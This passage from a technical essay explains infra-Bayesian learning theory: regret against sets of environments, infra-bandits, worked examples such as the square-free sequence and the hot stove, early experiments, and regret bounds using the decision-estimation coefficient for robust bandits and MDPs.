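A law guarantees the total reward the agent would get against an opponent who knows its policy and chooses whichever allowed distribution minimises that reward. Infra-Bayesians call this opponent Murphy. If observation 1 gives a reward of 0 and the others give 1, Murphy can limit the agent to 0.69 per round if it plays X and 0 if it plays Y, so the agent should play X.

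Write $\Lambda$ for a law, regarded as the set of all environments that obey it. A policy $\pi$ guarantees $\min_{\mu\in\Lambda}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(T)$, and the highest guarantee that any policy can offer is the maximin value of the law, here $0.69\,T$. Regret against a law is the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\Lambda}(\pi,T)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu\in\Lambda}V^{\pi'}_{\mu}(T)-\min_{\mu\in\Lambda}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(T).$$

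A class of laws is learnable if one family of policies drives $\mathrm{Reg}_\Lambda/T$ to zero for every law in the class. An ordinary environment is a law with only one member, and for such laws these definitions reduce to the earlier ones. Laws therefore help with incomplete knowledge but not with traps, and the two-button pair is still unlearnable.

Suppose a policy $\pi$ has regret of at most $f(T)$ against every law in a class. If the true environment $\mu$ obeys one of these laws, $\Lambda$, then

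$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(T)\ge\max_{\pi'}\min_{\nu\in\Lambda}V^{\pi'}_{\nu}(T)-f(T).$$

The true environment only has to obey some law in the class; it doesn't have to be a separate hypothesis there. It will often obey several laws, and the most favourable one then sets the guarantee. Suppose that in the example, observation 1 never occurs after Y, so Y would earn 1 per round. An agent that always plays X misses this but still has no regret against the first law. If the class also contains the law that observation 1 has a probability of at most 10 per cent after Y, a learner with low regret has to earn about 0.9 per round.

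Gelb illustrates the decision rule with a bet. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of two yes-or-no questions to ask. Each question is equally likely to have either answer. The other player can bet on an answer or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answers have no effect on the truth, values each bet at $0.5\times1.1-0.5=0.05$, and accepts. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega asks one that he gets wrong, so he loses $0.75-0.25\times1.1=0.475$ per round on average.

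Ingrid's hypothesis is a law that fixes the chances of the answers and leaves Omega's choice of question open. Whatever she bets, Omega could choose questions in a way that fits the law and makes her lose on average, so she declines. Bob could also protect himself with the hypothesis that he tends to get the questions he would answer wrongly, but someone has to think of that hypothesis in advance, while Ingrid needs no theory of Omega. If Omega picks questions by tossing a coin, Ingrid's caution makes her miss out on 0.05 per round until she learns a narrower law.

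### Pessimism within limits

Planning for the worst case seems likely to keep an agent from acting. One reader objected that in his worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, and that nobody chooses a plan by how well it handles that.

Part of the answer is that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't start from total ignorance. It has a prior over laws, and the Bayes-optimal policy maximises the average guarantee

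$$\sum_{\Lambda}\zeta(\Lambda)\min_{\mu\in\Lambda}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(T).$$

If every policy does equally badly under a law, that law adds the same amount to every policy's score and so doesn't affect the choice. Suppose a meteor may be about to hit the Earth, and that if it is, the only thing still worth doing is saying goodbye to friends. If a single law leaves open whether the meteor will hit, the agent plans for the worst case, an impact, and spends its time on goodbyes. If the agent instead has one law with the meteor and another without it, and considers both reasonably likely, it mostly plans for survival, because its choices matter much more if there is no meteor. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties go inside a law and which are expressed as probabilities over laws. The theory allows either and doesn't settle which is right for a given case.

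As with ordinary hypotheses, if a countable class of laws is learnable and every law has positive prior weight, the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. Computing these policies is usually intractable here too.

Worst-case planning also needs a different way of taking in evidence. Suppose a law allows two environments, $P$ and $Q$. In both, a fair coin is tossed. After tails the agent has no choice to make, and after heads it chooses between actions A and B:

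| Environment | Reward after tails | Heads, then A | Heads, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $Q$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, planning to play A gives an expected reward of 0.4 in $P$ and 0.3 in $Q$, so it guarantees 0.3. Planning to play B gives 0.65 and 0.25, so it guarantees only 0.25. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that ignores tails will compare a worst case of 0 for A with 0.5 for B, and switch from A to B. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by having the agent record, for each environment, the reward it could have expected from the branches that did not happen, and add it to the reward it can still get.

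### Learning a law from experience

In an infra-bandit, the limits on each observation depend only on the latest action, as in the example with X and Y. Every class of infra-bandits is learnable, even though Murphy knows how the agent learns and can choose favorable outcomes for a while to mislead it.

A simple rule is enough. The agent plays the action with the best average reward so far and never stops trying the others, but does so less and less often. Suppose X pays 0.69 per round on average, and Murphy lets Y pay 1 for 100 rounds and then nothing. After 45 rounds without reward, Y's average has dropped below 0.69 and the agent goes back to X. It has earned 100 in 145 rounds, or about 0.69 per round, so Murphy has not made it do noticeably worse than if it had played X throughout.

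The general proof works the same way. Let $c$ be the reward per round that the best action guarantees under the true law. After enough trials, this action's average reward is at least about $c$ whatever Murphy does. Apart from occasional trials, the agent plays only actions whose averages are at least as high, so it drops any action whose average falls too low. An action's early rewards make up for its later failures, and the fraction of rounds spent on trials goes to zero, so the agent's overall average is at least $c$ in the limit. The regret bounds for infra-bandits are similar to those for ordinary bandits.

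The result extends to laws with memory. A finite law has finitely many hidden states, and for each state and action it allows a convex set of distributions over the next observation and state. The law is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, whatever Murphy does within the law. Kosoy proved that every class of finite communicating laws is learnable.

This condition is harder to meet than the one for ordinary environments, because a partial description can allow traps that the real environment doesn't have. Suppose a room has a door that opens one time in ten. A law that doesn't specify the door's behaviour allows it to stay shut forever, so under this law, walking into the room may be irreversible. The law is therefore not communicating, even though the agent can get out in reality. A law under which the door opens at least one time in a hundred solves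 the problem, but the class has to include it.

When the interaction consists of separate episodes, an agent can learn a finite class by working out the best policy against each law and treating these policies as the arms of an adversarial bandit, whose rewards an opponent controls. Algorithms for such bandits earn about as much as the best arm, and the arm designed for a true law earns at least that law's maximin value. Kosoy considers this kind of algorithm irrelevant because it is blind trial and error among complete policies, and an intelligent agent should use the regularities themselves.

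### A finite game in place of an infinite world

Nothing suggests that the physical world has a small number of states. Kosoy pointed out in 2018 that a finite model can still be true of an infinite world if the model is a game rather than an environment. The modeler divides the world's infinitely many states into finitely many cells. The agent's hypothesis specifies only the current cell, and after every step an opponent chooses the exact state within it.

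A robot moves 0.7 metres per step along a 10-metre corridor divided into 50 cells of 0.2 metres. Each step takes it three or four cells forward, depending on where in the cell it started. Murphy chooses which, so the agent can count on three cells, or 0.6 metres, per step. This lower bound is true of the robot and only slightly too pessimistic.

Larger cells can make the model useless. If the cells are 1 metre long, a step either takes the robot into the next cell or leaves it in the same one. Murphy can put the robot back at the start of its cell after every step, so the law, though still true, doesn't guarantee that the robot ever leaves the first metre of the corridor, and it isn't communicating. Smaller cells give better guarantees but need more states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 50 cells along each of ten dimensions, there are about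 $10^{17}$ states.

The same method works for hidden states. An agent that can't see the state can keep a probability distribution over the possible states, and one can divide the space of these distributions into cells. Kosoy thought this might justify the finite MDPs that reinforcement learning researchers often rely on. The justification is only partial, because the game has an opponent in place of an ordinary finite MDP's fixed probabilities, and a learner with low regret in the MDP may do badly in the game.

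In the same proposal, Kosoy described fuzzy hypotheses, to which an environment can belong to varying degrees. If these degrees are chosen suitably, "do at least as well as this particular policy, whatever the environment" becomes a hypothesis an agent can learn.

### The square-free sequence again

Laws were meant to prevent failures like that of the bandit learner that plays the worthless action Y for as long as its observations follow the pattern 010101.... In the original version of the example, the observations have no value in themselves, and a single law that places no limits on them is enough to prevent the failure. Under this law, always playing X guarantees the full reward, while the flawed policy can get no reward because Murphy can produce the pattern.

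The failure returns when the observations matter more than the actions. Suppose, as in the example of the false promises, that playing Y costs 1, playing X costs nothing, and every observation of a 1 costs 10. Suppose also that each law in the class sets the same limits on the observations after either action. If a law keeps the probability of a 1 below 99 per cent, the pattern lasts at most 200 rounds on average, and the flaw costs almost nothing over a long life. If it allows a higher probability, Murphy can make the agent lose about 10 per round by showing 1s nearly all the time. Keeping up the pattern would cost the agent only 6 per round, 5 from the observations and 1 from playing Y, so Murphy won't bother. In both cases the flaw adds almost no regret. (If the laws can treat the two actions differently, the flawed policy has to play X now and then to check that the pattern persists,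 but the argument still works.)

Finite communicating laws deal with 010101... because one of them describes it exactly. None of them describes the sequence with a 1 in every square-free position. But some describe part of it, and this can be enough. No square-free number is divisible by 4 or 9, so the sequence obeys the law that every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0. A cycle of 36 states can represent this law. It leaves open a share of

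$$1-\tfrac14-\tfrac19+\tfrac1{36}=\tfrac23$$

of the positions, while the true share of 1s is $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.608.

A policy might play Y as long as the observations match the square-free sequence and then switch permanently to X. If Murphy puts a 1 in every open position, which the law allows, the agent loses $10\times\tfrac23$, or 6.67, per round. Murphy does better by producing the square-free sequence, which makes the agent lose 7.08 per round, with 6.08 coming from the 1s and 1 from playing Y. An agent that always plays X never loses more than 6.67 per round. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.41 per round against this law, however long the horizon, so no policy with this flaw can learn the class.

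How much of the sequence a law explains makes all the difference:

| Positions that must be 0 | Share left open | Loss per round if every open bit is 1 | Regret of the flawed policy per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Every 4th | 0.75 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Every 4th and 9th | 0.667 | 6.67 | 0.41 |
| Every 4th, 9th and 25th | 0.64 | 6.4 | 0.68 |

The law about every fourth bit is true but doesn't rule out the flaw, because Murphy can do more damage by filling all the open positions with 1s. In general, a law protects the agent from a mistake that loses 1 per round only if the agent's good luck, relative to the worst case the law allows, is less than 1 per round. Here that luck is 1.42 per round under the law about every fourth bit and 0.59 once the law also covers every ninth.

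The guarantee concerns total reward, which can lead to odd results in prediction tasks. Suppose the agent must guess each bit of a sequence in which every fourth bit is 0, and Murphy chooses the other bits after seeing the guess. An agent with low regret against this law will get at least about a quarter of its guesses right, but the correct guesses need not be about every fourth bit. On the square-free sequence, it could guess 1 every time and be right 61 per cent of the time, while always getting every fourth bit wrong. Kosoy doesn't regard this as a defect, because what matters is how well the agent does overall, and a wrong guess in one place might make other bits easier to guess.

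### The hot stove

A mathematician who had studied the theory for about three months with Kosoy as mentor saw a more serious problem in these examples. An agent has learned that the hot stove always burns its hand. If it rains and the agent stubs its toe, everything outside its knowledge is going about as badly as expected, and the agent must avoid the stove to keep its regret low. Then the rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If these pleasures are worth more than an unburned hand, and no law in the class accounts for them, low regret no longer requires the agent to avoid the stove, because it could touch the stove and still end up with more than its laws guarantee.

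Kosoy agreed that the bound permits this but doubted that a natural algorithm would do it. A typical algorithm with such a bound picks a law that is plausible given the evidence and follows the best policy for that law. It would touch the stove only if some plausible law made touching it worthwhile. This did not fully satisfy the mathematician, who found it strange that a change in the weather should cancel what the agent had learned. All agents have to explore, and exploring sometimes means getting burned, but this agent had already been burned many times.

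Even Kosoy's defence requires the agent to follow a sensible policy for the law it has picked, and a law can have several optimal policies. Suppose observation $q$ carries a loss of 1 and action $b$ a loss of 0.1, while observation $p$ and action $a$ carry none. Under complete ignorance, the worst case is an endless series of $q$, so "always play $a$" is optimal. "Play $a$, except play $b$ after seeing $p$" is also optimal, because $p$ never occurs in the worst case, but this policy incurs an unnecessary loss of 0.1 each time $p$ does occur.

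Kosoy's first idea was to count only policies that remain optimal when a little noise is added to the environment and then shrinks to zero. With noise, $p$ sometimes occurs even in the worst case, and playing $b$ is wasteful. A good learner would then have to converge to such a policy for the true law. Kosoy soon withdrew this proposal because two laws can be true at once, one stricter than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. For example, under a stricter law where playing $b$ after $p$ brings another $p$, the policy that plays $b$ is optimal.

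Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be able to settle whether to touch the stove, because touching it could always have some good effect elsewhere. This may be correct, but it concedes that a regret bound alone is a weaker guarantee than what we ordinarily mean by having learned something. The agent avoids the stove only because its algorithm is sensibly designed.

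### Why ordinary luck is hard to state as a law

One proposed remedy is to add laws about how well things go in general, such as "the stove always burns, and my average loss from everything else is at most $c$ per round". With such laws for many values of $c$, the agent could explain a run of good luck without becoming confused.

It is hard to specify the period over which to take the average. A law can require at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds. But a sequence like Gelb's coin, with ever longer runs of heads and tails, eventually violates every law with a fixed window, even though neither side ever becomes rare overall. A law about the average as time goes to infinity doesn't help either, because it allows any finite number of bad rounds first, and those could last the agent's whole lifetime.

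The remaining option is to average over the agent's lifetime. But then the law changes with the horizon, and learnability requires each hypothesis to stay the same as the horizon grows. Otherwise the class could contain the hypothesis that the stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then turns everything the agent touches to gold. The agent could test this only by touching hot stoves for half its life, and the loss would never become a small share of the total, however long it lived. If the gold instead came after 10,000 burns, the loss from testing the hypothesis would be a small share for a sufficiently long-lived agent.

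The false promises in Morse code also remain a problem if the agent's prior strongly favours laws that require Murphy to keep such promises over all other laws that would produce Morse code. When a message appears, the agent can reason that if Murphy were free to choose the bits, they would all be 1s, which are worse for the agent. It therefore obeys, and keeps obeying after each broken promise. A simplicity prior might help, but this is no clearer here than it is for ordinary hypotheses.

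The mathematician concluded that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical learning theory, though it is hard to tell by how much. In early 2023, people could prove very little about infra-Bayesian agents that was not also known to hold for AIXI. Many theorems were about the theory's own concepts, and few answered questions that people had asked before it existed. Kosoy objected to this distinction because the goal is a theory of agents, and the concepts are supposed to be part of that theory. Kosoy sees results about simple bandits as steps towards stronger bounds, and thinks a strong enough bound would be evidence that an algorithm has general intelligence.

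Both sides have a point, but the square-free example provides a guarantee that the classical theory lacks, one that holds when no hypothesis fully describes the environment. Nobody has provided a list of laws that is short enough for a real agent to use and detailed enough to explain most of its good fortune.

### The first experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, an agent for problems without states, and compared it with Bayesian agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. As a check, they first gave it a single hypothesis with no open questions, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior in four ordinary two-armed bandits.

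In the next test, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round in a way unknown to the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and it loses an average of 0.3 per round compared with the first arm. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better can lose an average of 0.5 per round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

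This comparison uses a badly chosen prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would also pull the second arm. They also say their agent is correct never to switch, even if the first arm keeps yielding more, because an opponent might be setting a trick. But the simple learner for infra-bandits would switch and still be guaranteed about 0.4 per round in the long run, since any trick must first give the learner enough extra reward to offset the later loss. With a class of narrower laws, the agent would have to learn in this way to achieve low regret.

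Another test uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second, open box. In this version, the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the open one always holds 1. If the predictor's accuracy is 90 per cent, taking only the closed box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 2. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy, taking one box above 55 per cent and both below. However, it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Kosoy pointed out that even AIXI would learn to take one box if the game were repeated, because it would notice that the money appears whenever it takes only the closed box. Other games with predictors are harder for ordinary learners.

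The most informative test has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues call this arm a trap, although pulling it has no effect on later rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign prior probabilities to both. Some of them are greedy, always taking the action that currently looks best, and the others use Thompson sampling.

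| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
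| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one that considers danger very unlikely. It gives up most of the available gain when nearly all worlds are safe, because it keeps choosing the arm with the lower reward.

The results are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull. With those figures, the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm this is will therefore avoid it whenever it thinks a risky world is more than 4 per cent likely. The infra-Bayesian agent acts like a Bayesian with any prior above that level, while the Bayesian agents that failed had a prior of 1 per cent. The experiment is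 a fair demonstration that a confident wrong prior is dangerous and that an agent can avoid the danger without choosing a prior on whether the world is risky, but it doesn't show that a moderately cautious Bayesian would do worse than the infra-Bayesian agent.

Aryal and colleagues present the agent as a proof of concept. It handles only a finite number of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and they note that its regret, measured against the best policy for the true environment, still grows in proportion to time. None of the tests involves an environment with states, so the experiments don't cover the finite laws that deal with the square-free sequence.

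## Learning rates for robust bandits and robust Markov decision processes

An agent can learn infra-bandits and finite communicating laws, but learnability alone does not limit how long this takes. The time depends heavily on the form of the laws. An agent can learn some equations after only a few mistakes, but inequalities can take longer to learn than any agent will live.

### Equations and inequalities

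Two toy models by Kosoy, both without randomness, show the difference. In one, every law is an equation. Suppose a machine has ten dials and two gauges, and the gauge readings always add up to a weighted sum of the dial settings. The agent does not know the ten weights. Murphy, the imaginary opponent, chooses how to divide the total between the gauges. The agent knows how the reward depends on the settings and readings.

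The agent assumes the weights that guarantee the highest reward among those that fit its observations so far, and sets the dials accordingly. If it then earns at least the guaranteed amount, it has no regret for that round, because the true weights cannot guarantee more. If it earns less, the readings contradict the assumed weights. The readings give a new equation that rules those weights out and removes at least one dimension in which the weights could still vary. The agent can therefore make at most ten such mistakes, no matter how many rounds it plays.

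In the other model, the laws are inequalities. Arms and hypotheses are both points on the unit sphere in $d+1$ dimensions. If $h$ is the true hypothesis, arm $a$ gives a reward of at least $h\cdot a$, so the best arm is $h$ itself, with a guaranteed reward of 1. Murphy can set the reward to exactly $1-\varepsilon$ on every arm whose guaranteed reward is at most $1-\varepsilon$. The agent then gets the same reward from almost every arm, and each pull rules out only the hypotheses within a distance of about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the arm.

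Searching the whole sphere this way takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ pulls. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is billions of rounds to eliminate a loss of 0.01 per round. If the reward always equalled $h\cdot a$, the agent could work out $h$ from 11 pulls. But the law only sets a minimum reward, so Murphy can hide the best arm by giving more than that minimum. For a horizon of $T$ rounds, Murphy can choose $\varepsilon$ so that the search lasts all $T$ rounds, and regret then grows roughly like $T^{1-2/d}$, or $T^{0.8}$ for $d=10$.

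### Linear bandits with incomplete laws

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, extended the model with equations to random outcomes. Imprecise bandits, later renamed robust bandits, are the infra-bandits of the previous section. If there are only a few arms, an algorithm for adversarial bandits works well, even when the laws are inequalities. If there are infinitely many, the agent has to learn about some arms from what it observes on others. The classical theory of linear bandits makes this possible by assuming that the expected reward is a linear function of the arm. Kosoy assumes only that the law changes from arm to arm in a regular way.

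One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and each road has one set of lights. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split between the two roads depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. If a light is red for $r$ seconds and green for $g$, a driver waits $r^2/(2(r+g))$ seconds on average. With 60 seconds of each on both roads, residents wait 15 seconds wherever they go. With 90 seconds of red on the beach road and 30 on the cinema road, and the remaining 30 and 90 seconds green, they wait about 34 seconds on the way to the beach and 4 on the way to the cinema. The worst case is that everyone goes to the beach. (Kosoy's model also includes drivers on a road that crosses the other two.)

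In this example, the agent can learn the expected number of trips and find the light settings with the best worst case. It can do this even though driving habits change unpredictably, which rules out a stochastic bandit, and a small change to the lights might send many drivers to the other destination, which rules out an adversarial linear bandit.

In general, after the agent plays arm $x$, hypothesis $\theta$ allows every distribution whose average outcome $\bar y$ satisfies

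$$F(x,\theta,\bar y)=0,$$

where $F$ is linear in $\theta$ and in $\bar y$. Let $Z$ be the dimension of the space of hypotheses and $W$ the number of independent equations. The rate also depends on two geometric parameters. One of them, $R$, resembles a condition number: it is large if the equations react strongly to some changes in the outcome and barely to others.

The other parameter, the sine, measures how steeply the solutions of the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the law confines the average outcome to a line. Each point on the line outside the disc has a distance from the disc and a distance from the part of the line inside the disc. The sine, $\sin\varphi$, is the smallest value that the ratio of the first distance to the second can approach. It is 1 if the line passes through the centre, and about 0.14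 if the line passes 0.99 from the centre. Moving that second line outwards by 0.009 moves the ends of the segment inside the disc by nearly 0.1, so a small error about the law can cause an error ten times as large about the worst case.

Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic, like UCRL2. It plays the best arm for the most favourable plausible hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set of plausible hypotheses substantially, and then chooses again. If the set of outcomes is finite, its regret is at most about

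$$Z^2R\left(1+\frac1{\sin\varphi}\right)\sqrt{WT}$$

for long horizons, up to constants and logarithms. The number of arms does not appear in the bound. Under an additional condition, which requires a clear gap between certain competing hypotheses, regret grows only logarithmically. This covers some repeated games with unknown payoffs for which the earlier bounds grew like $\sqrt T$.

These results require equations, and Kosoy reports that simple cases with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor bounds. If the agent observes only its reward, an equation can either fix the expected reward or leave it open, so useful partial laws generally need richer observations, such as traffic counts. Treating the square and higher powers of the reward as further outcomes enriches the observations a little, so that a law can connect, for example, the average reward with how much the reward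 varies.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a general theory of learning rates that doesn't require laws to be equations. It extends the work of Dylan Foster and colleagues, who introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021 for fully specified models. The coefficient measures how much an agent may be forced to lose per round through mistakes that its observations would not reveal.

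Suppose the agent has an estimate of how its actions affect outcomes and chooses actions at random from a distribution $p$. A near-mimic of the estimate is a model that would produce almost the same observations, meaning that its squared Hellinger distance from the estimate, averaged over the agent's actions, is at most $\varepsilon^2$. This distance is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from samples. The coefficient is the agent's largest expected regret per round under any near-mimic, when the agent chooses $p$ to minimize that largest regret.

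For example, suppose the estimate is that two slot machines each pay 1 with probability 1/2, and in each alternative model one machine's probability is higher by $g$. If the agent plays both machines equally often, the average squared distance between such a model and the estimate is about $g^2/4$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the near-mimics have $g$ up to 0.02, and the agent loses at most half of that, 0.01 per round, so the coefficient is about $\varepsilon$. If the agent played only the right-hand machine, it could lose 0.5 per round without finding out that the left-hand one always pays. Over $T$ rounds, an agent can tell models apart down to a distance of about $1/\sqrt T$, so its total regret is about $T\times1/\sqrt T=\sqrt T$.

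To extend this to laws, Appel and Kosoy first replaced the ordinary distance with a one-way distance between sets of distributions. The distance from a set $\Psi$ to a set $\Phi$ is

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{P\in\Psi}\min_{Q\in\Phi}D(P,Q).$$

Suppose one law puts the chance of rain between 40 and 50 per cent and another puts it between 30 and 70 per cent. If we measure distance as the difference in the chance of rain, the distance from the narrow law to the wide one is 0, because the wide law allows everything the narrow one does. The distance from the wide law to the narrow one is 20 percentage points, because the wide law allows a 70 per cent chance of rain and the narrow law allows at most 50. This asymmetry makes sense because data from a source that obeys the narrow law can never refute the wide one.

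The second change is that Appel and Kosoy compare the law's maximin value with the reward that the estimate predicts for the agent's actions. They do this because a law gives only a worst case for each action, and the worst case may not happen.

They also replaced the strict limit on which laws count as near-mimics with a gradual one, because the best classical algorithm gave no guarantee against laws just beyond the strict limit. In their fuzzy version, a law at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with at most half the weight, so the regret against it is at most twice the coefficient.

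Let $V_\Lambda$ be the maximin value per round of the law $\Lambda$, let $\hat P(a)$ and $\hat r(a)$ be the estimated distribution of outcomes and expected reward after action $a$, and let $w$ give each law a weight, with a total of at most 1. The fuzzy coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon=\max_{\hat P}\,\min_p\,\max_w\;\sum_\Lambda w(\Lambda)\left(V_\Lambda-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[\hat r(a)]\right),$$

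where the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_\Lambda w(\Lambda)\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\!\left[D^2(\hat P(a)\to\Lambda(a))\right]\le\varepsilon^2.$$

The outer maximum covers every possible estimate, because the agent cannot choose which estimate its data will produce. Although the hypotheses are laws, the estimate can be an ordinary probability model, because Appel and Kosoy proved that allowing sets of distributions as estimates would not raise the maximum.

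### Turning estimates into decisions

The algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, combines an estimator with a decision rule. In each round, the estimator predicts the outcome of every action. The decision rule then finds the distribution $p$ that attains the minimum in the coefficient for this estimate and draws an action from $p$. After each round, the algorithm discards every law whose total squared distance from the estimates so far is too large for a true law.

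For every law $\Lambda$ in the class, the regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\Lambda(T)\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2\delta T,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The number $\beta$ bounds the estimator's inaccuracy, which is the total squared distance from its predictions to a true law. The number $\alpha$ bounds its optimism, which is the total amount by which it overestimates the agent's reward. Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, and the last term accounts for those failures.

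In the classical theory, an accurate estimator cannot be very optimistic, but with laws it can. Suppose the true law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some arm, the arm yields 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. A reward of 0.9 is consistent with the law, so the estimator's inaccuracy is zero, yet it overestimates the reward by 0.1 every round.

Appel and Kosoy's estimator prevents both kinds of error by simulating a prediction market. Each law has its own bettor, which bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the law. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, and uses these odds as its predictions. If a law is true but the odds keep conflicting with it, its bettor tends to get richer. The bettor's wealth cannot exceed the fixed total, so the odds cannot conflict with a true law for long.

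One further bettor is a pessimist, who gains whenever the actual reward is lower than predicted. The pessimist starts with about half of all the wealth and so can at most roughly double its money, which limits how much the market can overestimate rewards. (A third kind of bettor, with a tiny share, only prevents division by zero.)

For a finite class of $n$ laws, the limits are

$$\beta=\ln\frac{2n}{\delta},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt T\left(2\sqrt{\ln2}+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right).$$

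With 1,000 laws, a million rounds and $\delta=0.001$, $\beta$ is about 14.5 and $\alpha$ about 5,400. If the coefficient equals $\varepsilon$, as it does for the two slot machines, regret is at most about $7{,}600+5{,}400+2{,}000=15{,}000$, or 0.015 per round. Multiplying the number of laws by 1,000 adds only about 7 to $\beta$.

For an infinite class, the estimator uses a finite list of laws such that every law in the class is close to one on the list. It widens each listed law to allow every distribution within a small distance, so whenever a law in the class is true, some widened law is also true. This method does not work for ordinary hypotheses, because each must be a single probability distribution and widening it produces a set of distributions.

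### Which classes have a power-law rate

A class is learnable at a power-law rate if, for some $q<1$, an algorithm can keep regret below a constant times $T^q$ for every law in it. This is stricter than ordinary learnability. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on regret, though it is weaker than its classical counterpart. If one leaves aside the estimator's errors, the bounds compare as follows:

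| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | None |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

When the coefficient shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, these exponents leave the best possible regret after a million rounds anywhere between 1,000 and about 32,000, ignoring constants.

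Even so, the bounds determine which classes have a power-law rate, provided that a good estimator exists. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm achieves such a rate. Estimations to Decisions achieves one if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimator's inaccuracy and optimism grow no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. The prediction market meets this condition on the estimator for every finite class with finitely many outcomes. For some infinite classes, estimation may be the obstacle to a power-law rate.

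The classical theory has a similar gap between its bounds. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) explains that the classical lower bound measures only how hard it is to choose actions, while the upper bound also includes how hard it is to estimate the model.

For robust linear bandits, the new theory improves on the 2024 result. The coefficient is at most about $R(1+1/\sin\varphi)\sqrt{WZ}\,\varepsilon$, and the estimator's inaccuracy is about $Z$, so $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{Z/T}$. Multiplying the coefficient by $T$ gives a regret of about

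$$Z\,R\left(1+\frac1{\sin\varphi}\right)\sqrt{WT}.$$

The factor $Z^2$ has become $Z$, as in the best bounds for ordinary linear bandits. With 100 dimensions, the bound is 100 times smaller. Because average regret falls like $1/\sqrt T$, guaranteeing a given average regret then takes 10,000 times fewer rounds.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A household robot can learn fairly reliable probabilities for its own movements, but not for the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on what the robot did last week. A robust MDP can describe this situation by allowing a convex set of distributions for every state and action. The finite laws of the previous section do the same, but in a robust MDP the agent can see the state. Most earlier research on robust MDPs assumed that the agent trains in a simulator and that each set contains only small deviations from that simulator. Appel and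 Kosoy instead let the agent learn from the real environment without knowing the sets in advance.

Their agent acts in $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. They treat the choice of a policy for a whole episode as a single action, and everything that happens in the episode as a single outcome. This turns the problem into a very large robust bandit.

The set of all robust MDPs of a given size has infinitely many dimensions, which makes estimation difficult. Appel and Kosoy avoid this difficulty by using much simpler laws. For each step and state, a simpler law recommends one action and guarantees a minimum expected value for the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. It does not constrain the results of other actions. Every robust MDP in the class has a simpler law that is true whenever the original is, and low regret against the simpler law implies low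 regret against the original.

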